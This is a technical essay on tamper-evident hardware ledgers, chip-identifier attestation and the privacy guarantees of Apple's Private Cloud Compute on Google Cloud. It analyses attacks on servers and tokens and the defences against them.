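An inclusion proof reveals only one record and some hashes, so the keeper can prove that a machine is listed without publishing the whole inventory. But serial numbers are short and often consecutive, so someone who received L₄ could hash likely values of record 4 until one matched. Adding a long random string to each record before hashing it prevents this. The signed root still reveals the number of entries, which a company might prefer to keep secret.

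### Proving that nobody changed the past

Suppose the keeper adds two entries, so that the ledger now has six. The new root is

N₅₆ = hash( 1 ∥ L₅ ∥ L₆ )
R₆ = hash( 1 ∥ R₄ ∥ N₅₆ )

A consistency proof is a short list of hashes showing that a newer log contains the older one unchanged. Here the list is just N₅₆. A reader who saved R₄ combines it with N₅₆ and checks that the result equals R₆. If the keeper had altered record 2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different value in place of R₄, and no choice of N₅₆ would make the reader's result equal R₆.

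The proof is slightly longer when the older ledger does not fill a complete branch of the tree. A reader who saved the root after three entries receives L₃, L₄, N₁₂ and N₅₆. The reader rebuilds the old root from N₁₂ and L₃, and the new root from all four values. A consistency proof for a ledger that has grown to 65,536 entries needs at most 17 hashes.

A simpler structure is the hash chain, in which every entry contains the hash of the one before. *Cascadia* (2026), a design for running AI models on a group of machines without central management, uses one on each machine to log events such as requests and changes in admission. Its verification command fails if anyone has altered a single byte. But a reader must check every entry between an old one and the newest to confirm that the chain links them, whereas the tree needs only a handful of hashes.

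In both structures, the keeper can alter an old record, recompute all the later hashes and sign the new result, and everything will match again. Only someone who kept an earlier root or hash somewhere the keeper does not control can detect the change.

### Repairs, resale and revocation

Data centres replace broken parts all the time, and old servers eventually leave. In an append-only ledger each change becomes a new entry. The two entries added above might look like this, in an invented example:

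| Entry | Machine | Event | Details recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Admitted | Processor, GPUs and motherboard; hash of the inspection file |
| 2 | B | Admitted | As above |
| 3 | C | Admitted | As above |
| 4 | D | Admitted | As above |
| 5 | B | Repaired | GPU 3 removed, new GPU fitted; hash of the new inspection file |
| 6 | C | Retired | Sold; certificate revoked |

Entry 3 stays in the ledger after the sale. If someone later finds an implant in machine C, investigators can still establish when the machine served users and which parts it contained.

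Keeping entry 3 also lets the new owner of machine C produce a valid inclusion proof of the machine's admission. But a reader has to know that no later entry cancels the admission, which an inclusion proof cannot show. In Cascadia, a machine is eligible if the group has admitted it and not revoked it. According to the design's description, a machine can reject a revoked peer only once it has learned of the revocation. An attacker who can delay that news can therefore keep a revoked machine in service for a while.

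One remedy is to keep a second tree, arranged by machine, that holds each machine's current status, and to record its root in the ledger at regular intervals. The keeper can then prove that machine C's status is "retired", or that a machine does not appear at all, and outsiders can check that the second tree agrees with the ledger's entries. Apple uses a log-backed map of this type in iMessage to let users detect false encryption keys for their contacts, and in 2024 it compared its PCC software log to that map. Alternatively, the operator can issue certificates that expire after a day or so and renew them only for machines still in good standing, so that a retired server loses its certificate without anyone having to be notified.

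Server retirement needs attention because the machines contain long-lived secrets. AppleInsider's *This is the first look at the inside of Apple's AI servers* (2026) reports that photographs of the inside of one of Apple's AI servers surfaced online in August 2026. Wherever the photographs came from, if a server leaves a data centre with a valid certificate, an attacker who obtains it has unlimited time to try to extract its keys.

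### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Websites had a similar problem. A browser trusts a website if one of many certification authorities has certified the site's key, and any of them could issue a false certificate for any site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, where anyone can look for suspicious ones. Laurie and colleagues wanted browsers to eventually reject unlogged certificates, which would force authorities to log every certificate.

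In September 2015, Google used the logs to discover a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it. Symantec said staff had created it during internal testing, and at first reported 23 such test certificates. Google found more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec then looked again and found another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016.

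Google found the certificate because it was watching the logs for its own name and knew it had not requested one. The logs did not stop Thawte from issuing the certificate, and nothing suggests that anyone had used it in an attack. But without the logs, Google might never have learned of it, and the first count of 23 would probably not have been revised.

### Different ledgers for different readers

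A dishonest keeper can defeat both kinds of proof by maintaining two ledgers. It shows auditors a ledger that lists only sound machines, and shows one chosen user another that also contains an attacker's machine. Each ledger has valid inclusion proofs and grows consistently, so neither the auditors nor the user will notice anything wrong. This attack, called a split view, is a particular danger for PCC because it would let an attacker target one person, which PCC's non-targetability requirement is supposed to rule out.

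The auditors and the user could expose the split by comparing roots. Two signed roots for the same number of entries but with different values are proof of misconduct, and the keeper cannot disown the signatures. In practice, users do not telephone auditors to compare hashes, so some designs give the job to witnesses, independent parties that countersign the roots:

1. The keeper sends each witness the new root and a consistency proof from the last root that witness signed.
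2. The witness checks the proof against its own saved copy, and countersigns the new root only if the two agree.
3. The user's device accepts a root only if enough witnesses have countersigned it.

A witness makes sure that everybody sees the same entries. It needs to store only one root per ledger and never has to see the machine records, so it cannot judge whether an entry is true.

How many signatures are enough depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are n witnesses and a device requires k signatures. Two conflicting ledgers would each need k, so at least

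2k − n

witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness refuses to do that. The keeper therefore cannot maintain a split view unless at least 2k − n witnesses cooperate. With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, a single dishonest witness is sufficient. Requiring four raises the number to three, but then the ledger cannot grow whenever two witnesses are offline. The witnesses also need to be independent in fact, for the same reasons as the roots of trust. Five companies that run the same witness program in the same cloud could all fail together.

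There are other ways to get everyone to look at the same history. *Agent Flight Recorder* anchors its log on a blockchain, so the blockchain's participants in effect act as witnesses. *Right to History* describes an older proposal by Chun and colleagues, Attested Append-Only Memory, which builds the append-only record into the trusted part of a machine. A group of machines using it could tolerate faults in up to half of its members, compared with a third for earlier methods, with about a 4% loss of speed. Using this method for a hardware ledger would be somewhat circular, since the ledger is there partly in case trusted hardware fails.

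### Five attacks on a fleet with a ledger

How much a ledger helps depends on the attack and on whether anyone uses the ledger to reject machines or only reads it afterwards.

| Attack | What a ledger does about it |
|---|---|
| Using an unlisted machine | Prevents it if users' devices, or something they trust, reject unlisted machines |
| Swapping a component | Reveals it at the next check, if the component has an identity that is hard to copy |
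| Cloning a listed machine's identity | Misses it |
| Rewriting history | Reveals it to anyone with an earlier root; witnesses can prevent it |
| Altering a machine before its admission | Misses it, but helps to find similar machines later |

An attacker might plug an unlisted server into the fleet. If the user's device requires an inclusion proof before it encrypts a prompt, the server never receives any prompts. But when the ledger is used only for audits, the server can handle prompts until someone compares the machines in use with the entries. Certificate Transparency leaves a short gap even when it is enforced, because a log can promise to add a certificate and do so later. Apple's rules for certificate logs limit this delay to 24 hours. A hardware ledger doesn't need this gap, because installing a server takes far longer than adding an entry, so the operator can wait for the entry before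 sending the server any prompts.

The attacker may instead get the server listed, by bribing an inspector or stealing access to the system that writes the entries. Every reader can then see the entry, but it is unclear who would recognise the machine as an extra one. Google could spot a false certificate for google.com because it knew which certificates it had ordered, whereas a member of the public who reads that a fleet contains processor 48213 cannot tell whether it belongs there. It would help to compare the ledger with Google's purchase records, Intel's and NVIDIA's shipping records, or an auditor's count of the machines. This seems to me the weakest point in the analogy with Certificate Transparency, because publishing a hardware ledger does little unless some reader has independent knowledge of the hardware.

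If someone replaces a part after admission, the ledger still lists the old one. If the part is a GPU with its own key, the replacement cannot sign as the original, so the next comparison with the ledger will fail. Similarly, Apple's attestation servers issue no attestation for a customer's device if they cannot recognise it as genuine Apple hardware, according to Apple's security documentation. But a memory module with a copied serial number would pass the ledger comparison, and so would an interposer. A technician could also fit a malicious part after one inspection and remove it before the next, so the time between inspections matters.

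A clone is harder to deal with. If an attacker extracts the keys of a listed server and loads them into another computer, that computer can present the server's ledger entry, a valid inclusion proof and the original's chip identifier. The ledger does not reveal the clone, because the original machine is still in the fleet and its entry is accurate.

A device could be cloned before it is recorded in the ledger. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025) covers how manufacturers put keys into devices and how they guard the private keys they hold. If a factory generates a device's key outside the chip and then loads it, somebody at the factory could keep a copy. A chip that generates its own key avoids this risk. According to *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox*, Apple says the camera sensors in its photo authentication system generate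 their own keys and never release the private key.

An attacker might also try to erase the evidence, for instance by deleting the entry for a server that leaked prompts. Anyone who saved an earlier root will find that the consistency proof fails. The failed proof doesn't show which entry changed, so investigators would also need an old copy of the records to find it. If only the keeper has old roots, nobody outside will notice the deletion. With witnesses, the altered ledger would not get enough signatures, and devices would reject it.

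The last attack takes place before the server is recorded. If an implant gets past the factory images and the checks on arrival, the ledger lists the server as sound, and every later proof confirms only that it is listed. The ledger becomes useful once someone discovers the implant in one server. The operator can then find every other server with parts from the same batch and take them out of service, provided the entries identify individual parts and their suppliers, not just whole servers.

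### What Apple has disclosed about its ledger

Apple has published very little about how its own ledger handles any of this.

| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | The ledger covers all Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet | What an entry contains, who inspects the machines, who writes the entries, and how repairs and retirements appear |
| Readers | The ledger is "cryptographically verifiable" | Who can verify it, and whether users' devices require an inclusion proof |
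| Witnesses | Nothing | Whether anyone outside Apple stores or countersigns the roots |

Converge Digest's account of Krstić's keynote in June 2026 adds no detail on these points and mentions only "cryptographically verifiable hardware inventories". In its announcement that month, Apple promised to update the PCC Security Guide later in the year. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' published documents, has captured the guide's table of contents. The table lists a chapter on hardware integrity and an appendix on the protocol for querying the software log, but no title mentions Google Cloud or a hardware ledger. ConductAtlas dates this version to 14 August 2026 and last captured the guide on 21 October.

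Apple's rules for other companies' certificate logs forbid split views, in which an operator presents conflicting versions of the tree at different times or to different parties. Apple has not said whether its own hardware ledger meets this standard, or how an outsider could check.

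## Matching a running machine to its record

A ledger of inspected machines protects users only if a verifier can tell that the machine now answering is listed in it. Ordinary attestation cannot establish this, because a processor in a guarded data centre and one in a basement produce equally valid evidence. Attacks such as TEE.fail and WireTap can extract the keys from the processor in the basement.

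### The relay attack

Suppose an organisation publishes certificates for its machines, and verifiers insist on seeing one. If the certificates do not identify particular processors, an attacker can borrow them. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes the attack roughly as follows:

1. The attacker runs the approved software on a machine they can open, and obtains genuine attestation evidence from it.
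2. The attacker downloads the organisation's certificates, which are public because verifiers need them.
3. The attacker sends both to the verifier.
4. The verifier finds every signature valid and does not notice that the evidence and the certificates belong to different machines.

The user then encrypts data for the attacker's machine, where the attacker can read it off the memory bus. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called mix-and-match. The confidential virtual machine runs on the attacker's hardware, while the attacker forwards all questions about the platform to an honest server in a real cloud.

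### Checking the chip identifier

The organisation can prevent this by signing a chip identifier, a number unique to one processor that also appears in the processor's attestation evidence or vendor certificate. For Intel's SGX and TDX, this can be the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), which Intel includes in its certificate for the processor's provisioning key. AMD's SEV-SNP puts a CHIP_ID in each attestation report, and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) has a similar field. The verifier accepts a machine only if its identifier is on the organisation's list, so it rejects the basement processor.

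The check still works when the attacker holds a key stolen from another chip. Suppose the list contains processor 42, and the attacker has extracted the provisioning key of processor 17. The attacker can sign any measurements, but the verifier also requires Intel's certificate for the key, which contains the number 17. Changing the number to 42 would invalidate Intel's signature. Sending Intel's certificate for processor 42 would not work either, because it contains a different public key, so the attacker's signature would fail. To pass the check, the attacker would need processor 42's key or Intel's signing key.

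With a list, the verifier therefore depends only on the keys of the listed processors, not on those of every processor Intel has certified.

The verifier has to take the identifier from a source the attacker cannot rewrite. Someone with a stolen AMD chip key could put any CHIP_ID into a forged report. AMD's certificate for that key also contains the identifier, so the verifier should compare the two.

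An attacker could forward a listed machine's genuine evidence, so a matching identifier does not by itself show that the prompt will go to that machine. Putting the guest's public key in the evidence is meant to prevent this, although researchers have found attacks on several ways of doing so. Sakurai argues that the identifier check also helps against forwarding, because if the evidence covers the server's own key, the attacker needs the matching private key from a listed machine, which would require physical access. This argument sets aside keys that leak through software bugs, so it is weaker than the argument about stolen attestation keys.

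### TEE Anchor from provisioning to revocation

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, turns this check into a small certificate system that an organisation can run for itself.

An administrator provisions each machine once. They check the chip maker's certificate or the attestation report against the chip maker's root certificate, then read the chip identifier. They put the identifier and the type of TEE into a new certificate, sign it with a key that chains to the organisation's own root, and publish the chain. They could instead sign the machine's attestation key, but that key changes with every security update. Intel defines the PPID as independent of the version of the platform's trusted components, so one certificate can remain valid through many updates.

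The verifier first performs ordinary attestation and stops if that fails. It then checks the organisation's certificate chain and compares the identifier and TEE type in the certificate with those in the chip maker's evidence.

The organisation revokes a machine's certificate when it sells or retires the machine, or learns that someone has compromised it. It does not have to wait for the chip maker, which can take a while to act. Checking the revocation list is optional, though, and a verifier that skips the check could accept a retired server until its certificate expires.

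In Sakurai's tests, the extra verification took about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, which added 36% to the ordinary verification time, and about 5.5 milliseconds on SGX. Checking the revocation list added at most one millisecond, and provisioning took about six or seven milliseconds. Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

Sakurai contrasts these figures with the time Rezabek and colleagues measured for a TPM to produce a fresh signed statement about software, which was about 550 milliseconds for a hardware TPM and 300 for a virtual one. But TEE Anchor's 5.2 milliseconds is the time the verifier spends checking certificates, not the time it takes to produce a statement. Half a second would also rarely matter to a server that reuses an attested key for many prompts. A better argument for TEE Anchor is that it does not depend on another chip with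 flaws of its own. In an attack called TPM-Fail, researchers recovered TPM keys without physical access.

Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, whether through poor management or through hardware compromised in the supply chain. The organisation is responsible for its own security and purchasing. This exclusion matters a good deal for a system like PCC, whose stated reason for keeping a ledger is supply-chain attacks. An interposer inside a listed server leaves the chip identifier unchanged, so the identifier check can extend the value of a good inspection but cannot detect an interposer that the inspection missed.

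### Who signs for the machine

Four other published designs connect attestation evidence to an organisation or a place.

| Design | What the signature covers | Who signs | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | An attestation key reserved for one cloud provider | AMD | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | A platform identifier and the owner's name | The owner, or another party on its behalf | Intel SGX and TDX |
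| Data Center Execution Assurance | The host's boot measurements, and the identity of its TPM | The TPM signs the measurements; the cloud provider certifies the TPM | Intel TDX in the prototype |
| Proof of Cloud registry | A chip identifier and the machine's physical location | An alliance of organisations | Intel TDX in the first ceremony |
| TEE Anchor | A chip identifier | Any organisation | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA |

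The Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) replaces the key an AMD chip normally uses to sign its reports. AMD derives the VLEK from a secret seed it holds for each registered cloud provider. The provider requests a key for a particular machine and installs it, so a valid report identifies that provider. AMD intends VLEKs for cloud providers, so they are poorly suited to a customer that wants to keep its own list. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* instead refers SEV-SNP customers to certificates for chip-specific keys, which identify the chip but do not by themselves show that Google runs it.

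Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) are closest to TEE Anchor. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner. The endorsement identifies the platform by its PIID, which also appears in Intel's evidence. The signer may not be the owner, so a verifier has to decide which signers it trusts to endorse ownership for which owners.

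The PIID covers a whole server, which may contain several processors. *Mind the Gap*, an article by Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in TEEs, says that an Intel-signed manifest ties the PIID to the permanent identifiers of those processors. An operator can reset the server to get a new PIID, which makes every earlier endorsement useless. This helps after a key theft because, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, quotes forged under the old identity will then fail against current endorsements. Sakurai lists resettable identifiers as future work for TEE Anchor.

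When that forum post appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, which it has since begun to release. In a later forum post in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel moderator Benny_Intel announces the first version of a program that extracts the identifiers.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the design by Rezabek and colleagues, uses a TPM as a second root of trust. The confidential virtual machine places a hash of the TPM's public attestation key in its Intel quote. The verifier requests evidence from both sources with a fresh nonce, compares the boot measurements that appear in both, and checks that the cloud provider certified the TPM. On a server where the tenant installs the host software, the hardware allows the attestation key to sign only if the server started the approved hypervisor.

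Unlike POE and TEE Anchor, DCEA therefore covers the host's software. An operator could run a malicious hypervisor on a correctly endorsed server and use it for side-channel attacks, one of the threats that led Apple to include the host in PCC's evidence. But Rezabek and colleagues' security proof assumes the attacker cannot forge hardware signatures. Someone with a stolen Intel key could apparently rent a server in the right cloud, forge an Intel quote containing the hash of that server's TPM key, and forward the TPM's genuine responses. Checking the Intel chip identifier against a list would stop this, so DCEA seems to need such a list too.

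The Proof of Cloud registry is a separate project from the paper of the same name. Sakurai describes it as a signed, append-only record that several independent organisations manage together. Members witness the machines in person, and adding a machine requires a majority vote. zkVerify (2025), one of the members, reports that participants in the first ceremony attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, using random challenges and comparing hashes of their results. According to the forum post, only this human inspection was in operation. DCEA and continuous monitoring were planned but had not been added, and the public could not yet query the registry.

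Google now runs its own public registry of TDX hosts. Its customer tutorial, *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, shows how to extract the PPID from a quote and look it up in the registry. The example record contains a zone and the time Google last provisioned the host's certificates. Google also places a hash of the customer's project, zone and virtual machine in the quote, so that the customer can detect evidence from someone else's virtual machine.

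This closes a gap the forum post described. Google publishes its firmware, so anyone with a TDX server could run it at home and produce a quote that looked as if it came from a Google data centre. Flashbots has added the lookup to its verification software, but would prefer POE because any hosting company could adopt it. The tutorial mentions no signature on the records and no history of changes, so a customer has to trust whatever Google's server returns that day. An append-only ledger with independent witnesses would remove much of the need for that trust.

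### Why ownership does not prove location

An endorsed server keeps its identifier when someone removes it from a data centre. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that a dishonest operator could remove one. The server would keep producing valid evidence until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. The same is true of a stolen server that nobody has reset. DCEA does not solve the problem, because the TPM leaves with the motherboard.

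Short-lived endorsements limit the damage. If endorsements last for a time T and a server disappears at a random moment, its endorsement remains valid for another

T / 2

on average. Intel's POE software uses a default lifetime of five years, which gives an average of two and a half years. Renewing every 30 days would reduce this to 15 days. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, partly because their format has no way to revoke an individual endorsement. An operator can revoke a certificate higher up the chain, but that cancels every endorsement beneath it. Frequent renewal also helps only if the renewal system notices that the server has gone. If it simply renews everything on an old list, the stolen server could remain valid indefinitely.

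Measuring network delay gives some direct evidence of location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a machine that answers within t milliseconds is at most

100 t kilometres

away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A one-millisecond answer rules out another continent but not a building across the street. Producing a TDX quote on Google Cloud took about 50 milliseconds in Rezabek and colleagues' tests, so timing the quote itself would leave a radius of 5,000 kilometres. They also object that network noise makes such estimates inaccurate.

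Some providers promise more than an inspection can support. Phala, a member of the Proof of Cloud alliance, advertises that anyone can confirm the physical location of its machines and immediately detect relocated hardware. A witness can confirm where a server was during the ceremony, but detecting a later move immediately would require continuous monitoring.

Proof of ownership would also be insufficient for PCC on Google Cloud, because Google owns the machines. An endorsement from Google would show that a processor is part of Google's fleet, but not that Apple has accepted that particular server. Apple needs its own list of accepted servers, and TEE Anchor shows that an organisation can sign for machines without the chip maker's help.

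### Identities for the other parts

A processor's identifier covers only the processor, so it would still match if a technician replaced a GPU, a network card or the management controller (the small computer staff use to operate the server remotely). *Platform Security Services Overview* (Cabre, Chaudhari and Chowdhury, 2023) therefore defines platform attestation as a check on the hardware, firmware and software components of the whole machine. *Intel profile* (2024), a draft on attestation formats, notes that devices with their own attestation capabilities may be added to a machine's configuration dynamically.

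A server's parts matter for different reasons. A GPU handles the prompt in plaintext. A network card should see only encrypted prompts, but it can usually read and write parts of the host's memory directly. An intruder who controls the management controller may be able to rewrite the server's firmware, as in the attack on AMD's Milan processors.

The ledger should also group these identities by machine. Suppose machine A contains processor 42 and GPU 1, and machine B contains processor 43 and GPU 2. If the organisation keeps separate lists of approved processors and approved GPUs, a verifier would accept evidence from processor 42 and GPU 2 together, although they are in different machines. With a record for each machine, the verifier could detect the mismatch.

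Such records would supply the outside evidence that verifiers lacked when the TEE.fail researchers used another machine's NVIDIA report. An attacker who had cloned processor 42 would then still need fresh evidence from GPU 1. Someone still has to compare the machine's evidence with its record. When the security company CENSUS evaluated TDX with NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud, it used Intel's service to check the processor and NVIDIA's to check the GPU. Neither service could be expected to have a record of which GPU Google had installed with which processor.

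### What public lists reveal and whom they shut out

A public registry can reveal the size of a company's fleet, where its machines are, and when it adds or replaces them. Bronk and colleagues warn that the PIID lets observers track a platform from one attestation to the next, and that an endorsement reveals the platform's owner to everyone who receives it. They note that resetting the platform limits the tracking.

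Lookups can also expose users. If a phone fetched Google's record for a processor before every prompt, Google could learn the phone's network address and the server it was about to use. That would conflict with the aim of a service designed to stop an attacker from singling out a user's requests. Sending an inclusion proof with the attestation evidence avoids the lookup.

Rezabek and colleagues suggest two ways to hide the identifiers. The confidential virtual machine could itself compare the evidence and release only a yes or no, but an attacker with a stolen Intel key could run a fake virtual machine that always answers yes. Alternatively, the machine could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince the verifier that an identifier is on an approved list without revealing which one. This would be safer, but Rezabek and colleagues expect cloud providers to be reluctant to publish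 the information it requires.

Hiding identifiers also makes cloned machines harder to detect. If the same identifier appears in two places at once, somebody has probably cloned a machine, but only a party that sees both appearances can notice. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public log of attestation keys partly for this reason. A company that does not want to publish its inventory could let a few independent auditors see the identifiers instead, but users would then have to trust the auditors to look for duplicates.

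The strongest objection to these lists comes from people who build open networks, where anyone with suitable hardware can offer computing power. The WireTap paper recommended that such networks stop accepting arbitrary parties as trusted members. According to the forum post, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them. As a result, an independent operator with sound hardware and a locked room now needs someone's endorsement to join them.

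One reader asked whether the post's advice amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author accepted that concentration is a drawback and hopes that POE will reduce it, because smaller hosting companies could sign endorsements on the same terms as large ones. This seems only partly right, because a little-known host would still have to persuade verifiers to trust its signature, while most would probably accept Google's on the strength of its name.

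The Proof of Cloud registry is another option for smaller hosts. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* presents it as an alternative to an "Elite Club" of technology giants. But the registry relies on inspecting every processor in person, which is slow, and the members who vote on new machines include companies that might compete with the applicant.

Admitting more operators also helps reliability more than privacy. According to the forum post, when several operators run the same program, one honest operator can expose a false result, but each operator that holds a secret is another party that might leak it. An inference service can limit this exposure by sending each prompt to just one machine. Each user still depends on whichever operator receives the prompt, though, and a careless newcomer raises the average risk. There is therefore a good security case for excluding hosts that nobody has inspected,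 although doing so reduces competition and hurts users who want an operator outside the United States. Apple already selects the machines in PCC, so this objection applies much more to open networks than to Apple's ledger.

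## What a user's device checks and what the measurements leave out

A list of accepted machines can protect a prompt only if it is checked before a server decrypts the prompt. For PCC's original servers, which use Apple's own chips, the user's device does much of this checking. Apple has described the procedure in detail, and researchers have tested parts of it from the outside.

### One request from start to finish

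The steps below combine Apple's 2024 description with the findings of *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, which traced the client software on Macs and an iPhone. A node is one PCC server.

1. The device shows Apple's identity service that it may use PCC, and receives a long-lived token. The service issues it with a blind signature, which means that it signs the token without seeing its final form and cannot later match the token to an account.
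2. The device exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens, which also carry blind signatures.
3. The device asks for nodes. A load balancer picks a subset that are probably free, and the device receives their attestations.
4. The device checks each node's certificate and attestation. It rejects any node whose software measurements do not match a release in Apple's public log.
5. The device encrypts the prompt, then encrypts the prompt's key separately for each node that passed.
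6. The device sends the encrypted request and a one-time token through a relay. A PCC gateway checks the token, and a node decrypts the prompt, runs the model and returns the answer.

Another company runs the relay, which receives the user's network address but cannot decrypt the request. The relay withholds the address from the node that reads the request. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) names Cloudflare as the relay operator and compares the one-time tokens to arcade coins, which work in a machine without identifying the buyer.

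The software log in step 4 makes it hard for Apple to secretly give some nodes a special build, because devices refuse to send prompts to nodes running a build that is not in the log. As Mortensen points out, a build's presence in the log does not show that anyone has reviewed it. Apple promised in 2024 to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, so a device may send prompts to a release that no outsider has had a chance to inspect. If reviewers later found a fault, the log would show which release contained it, but devices would already have sent prompts to nodes running that release.

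Live servers do not follow the published protocol exactly. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* found that PCC accepted tokens taken from a different Mac, accepted a "one-time" token between two and five times, and did not verify the signature on the long-lived token. Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the checks. Researchers at Ohio State University showed that malware could copy a victim's tokens to another Mac if the victim approved a system prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* (2026). The thief could then use up the victim's daily allowance.

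These faults let people use the service without permission, but neither group reported reading anyone else's prompts. The faults arise partly because Apple designed the tokens not to reveal to PCC which device holds them, which also makes it hard for PCC to detect that a token has moved.

### When one node checks another

An AI agent may call several tools on several servers to answer one request. If the user's device had to check every server first, the answer would take longer and the device would have to stay connected throughout. Apple's revised PCC Security Guide therefore describes transitive trust, in which a node validates other nodes' attestations on the device's behalf. The guide's table of contents, which ConductAtlas captured, also lists an agent that runs on "proxy nodes" and coordinates tools across the fleet.

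Suppose the phone checks node A, and A passes part of the request to node B. The phone has verified A's software, including the code A uses to check B. That check is reliable only if the code is correct, A's list of acceptable releases is up to date, and A's hardware is sound. An attacker who has extracted A's keys can skip the check and send the prompt anywhere. If the phone checked B itself, a compromised A could still leak whatever it had decrypted, but it could not make the phone accept a fake B.

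PCC on Google Cloud seems to have a similar dependence inside a single server. Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input, so that a bug in the code that reads incoming requests should not expose them. The prompt presumably still has to reach the virtual machine that runs the model, so some check must decide which virtual machine may receive it. Apple has not described that check.

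### Where the ledger and the second root come in

Apple has not said whether the user's device, a PCC node or only the enrolment process checks the hardware ledger and the second root of trust. The choice affects how much a user has to trust:

| Place of the check | What the user relies on | When an unlisted machine could still get prompts |
|---|---|---|
| On the device | The device's software and an honest ledger | If someone adds the machine to the ledger |
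| In a PCC node | The same, plus that node's code and hardware | Also if an attacker controls the checking node |
| Only at enrolment | The enrolment staff and the safety of every credential they issued | Also if an attacker steals or misuses a credential |

The June announcement says that Apple's devices will trust only PCC software that Apple has approved, a requirement that concerns software and not individual machines. It also says that two roots underlie the "software attestation", which suggests that the second root signs evidence while the machine is in service. Apple says only that it maintains a ledger. On the Apple silicon servers, inspectors examine a machine once, and the user's device later checks the resulting certificate. Apple may well have kept this arrangement for Google's machines, in which case the device would never need to see the ledger.

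In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked what evidence users can get about where PCC processed a given request. An inclusion proof checked on the device would answer part of that question if the ledger entry recorded the machine's location.

### Five compromised machines among ten thousand

Inspectors may miss an implant, so Apple's 2024 design is meant to keep a chosen person's prompts away from the few nodes an attacker might control. Apple calls this target diffusion. The load balancer can read which model is requested, along with a one-time token, but nothing that identifies the user. An attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer requests by network address. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) notes that target diffusion also reduces the harm from hardware that leaks data.

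Suppose an attacker has tampered with 5 machines in a fleet of 10,000 and cannot influence the routing. The chance that a given request reaches one of them is

5 / 10,000 = 1 / 2,000

An attacker who could steer requests would need to alter only one machine to read everything the target sends. Non-targetability rules out steering, so reading half of one person's prompts would require altering about 5,000 machines, or half the fleet. If inspectors can recognise the implant, ten random inspections would find at least one altered machine with a probability of 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%.

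The protection is weaker over many requests. Someone who sends ten requests a day for a year sends 3,650, and the chance that at least one reaches a compromised machine is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 84%

The attacker would expect to see about two of that person's prompts, at unpredictable times. This would frustrate a spy who wants one particular message, but it would matter much less to a criminal who will take anybody's data. If the fleet handled 100 million requests a day, the five machines would receive about 50,000 of them.

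The sum also changes because the device encrypts each request to several nodes. If only one of them ever receives the request, the chance stays at 1 in 2,000. But an attacker who can also copy the encrypted traffic could take it to any compromised node that has a key. For a request encrypted to k nodes, the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ᵏ ≈ k / 2,000

Apple has not published k. If k were 10, the chance would be about 1 in 200. The same formula applies when an agent passes the contents of a request through k nodes in turn, but then the attacker would not need to copy any traffic.

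| Situation | Chance that the attacker can read a given request |
|---|---|
| One node receives the request | 1 in 2,000 |
| Ten nodes can decrypt it, and the attacker can copy the traffic | About 1 in 200 |
| One node receives it, in a region with 500 nodes that include all five compromised ones | 1 in 100 |
| The attacker can steer the request | Certain |

The encryption vendor IronCore Labs pointed out the limit in the third row. The relay hides individual users, but an attacker could still target a region. A supply-chain attacker who knows which data centre serves a city could focus on shipments to that building.

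An attacker who controls the load balancer could also offer a compromised node to everyone more often than chance would. Apple says outsiders can audit the selection statistically. An audit would detect a larger bias sooner. With k = 10 and 10,000 nodes, a fair load balancer would include each node in about one subset out of 1,000. After 10,000 recorded subsets, an ordinary node would have appeared about 10 times and a node offered twice as often about 20 times, but roughly 35 honest nodes would also have reached 20 by luck. After 100,000 subsets, the counts would be about 100 and 200, and luck would no longer explain the difference. In practice, the load balancer prefers nodes that are free, so honest selection isn't perfectly even and an auditor would need more data.

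An attacker who compromises a node may also be able to tell which of the captured requests came from the same device. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* describes a value stored with each one-time token that links that token to the device's long-lived token. The node that processes a request receives everything needed to make this link. The link does not reveal the user's name, though a captured prompt might contain it.

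### A settings file that attestation did not cover

Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, found a path traversal flaw in the program that sets up a PCC node when it starts. The program unpacks software packages with full administrator rights, but it did not properly check where the files would end up, so a hostile package could put files outside its own folder. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that a function for validating the package configuration was empty in Apple's published source code.

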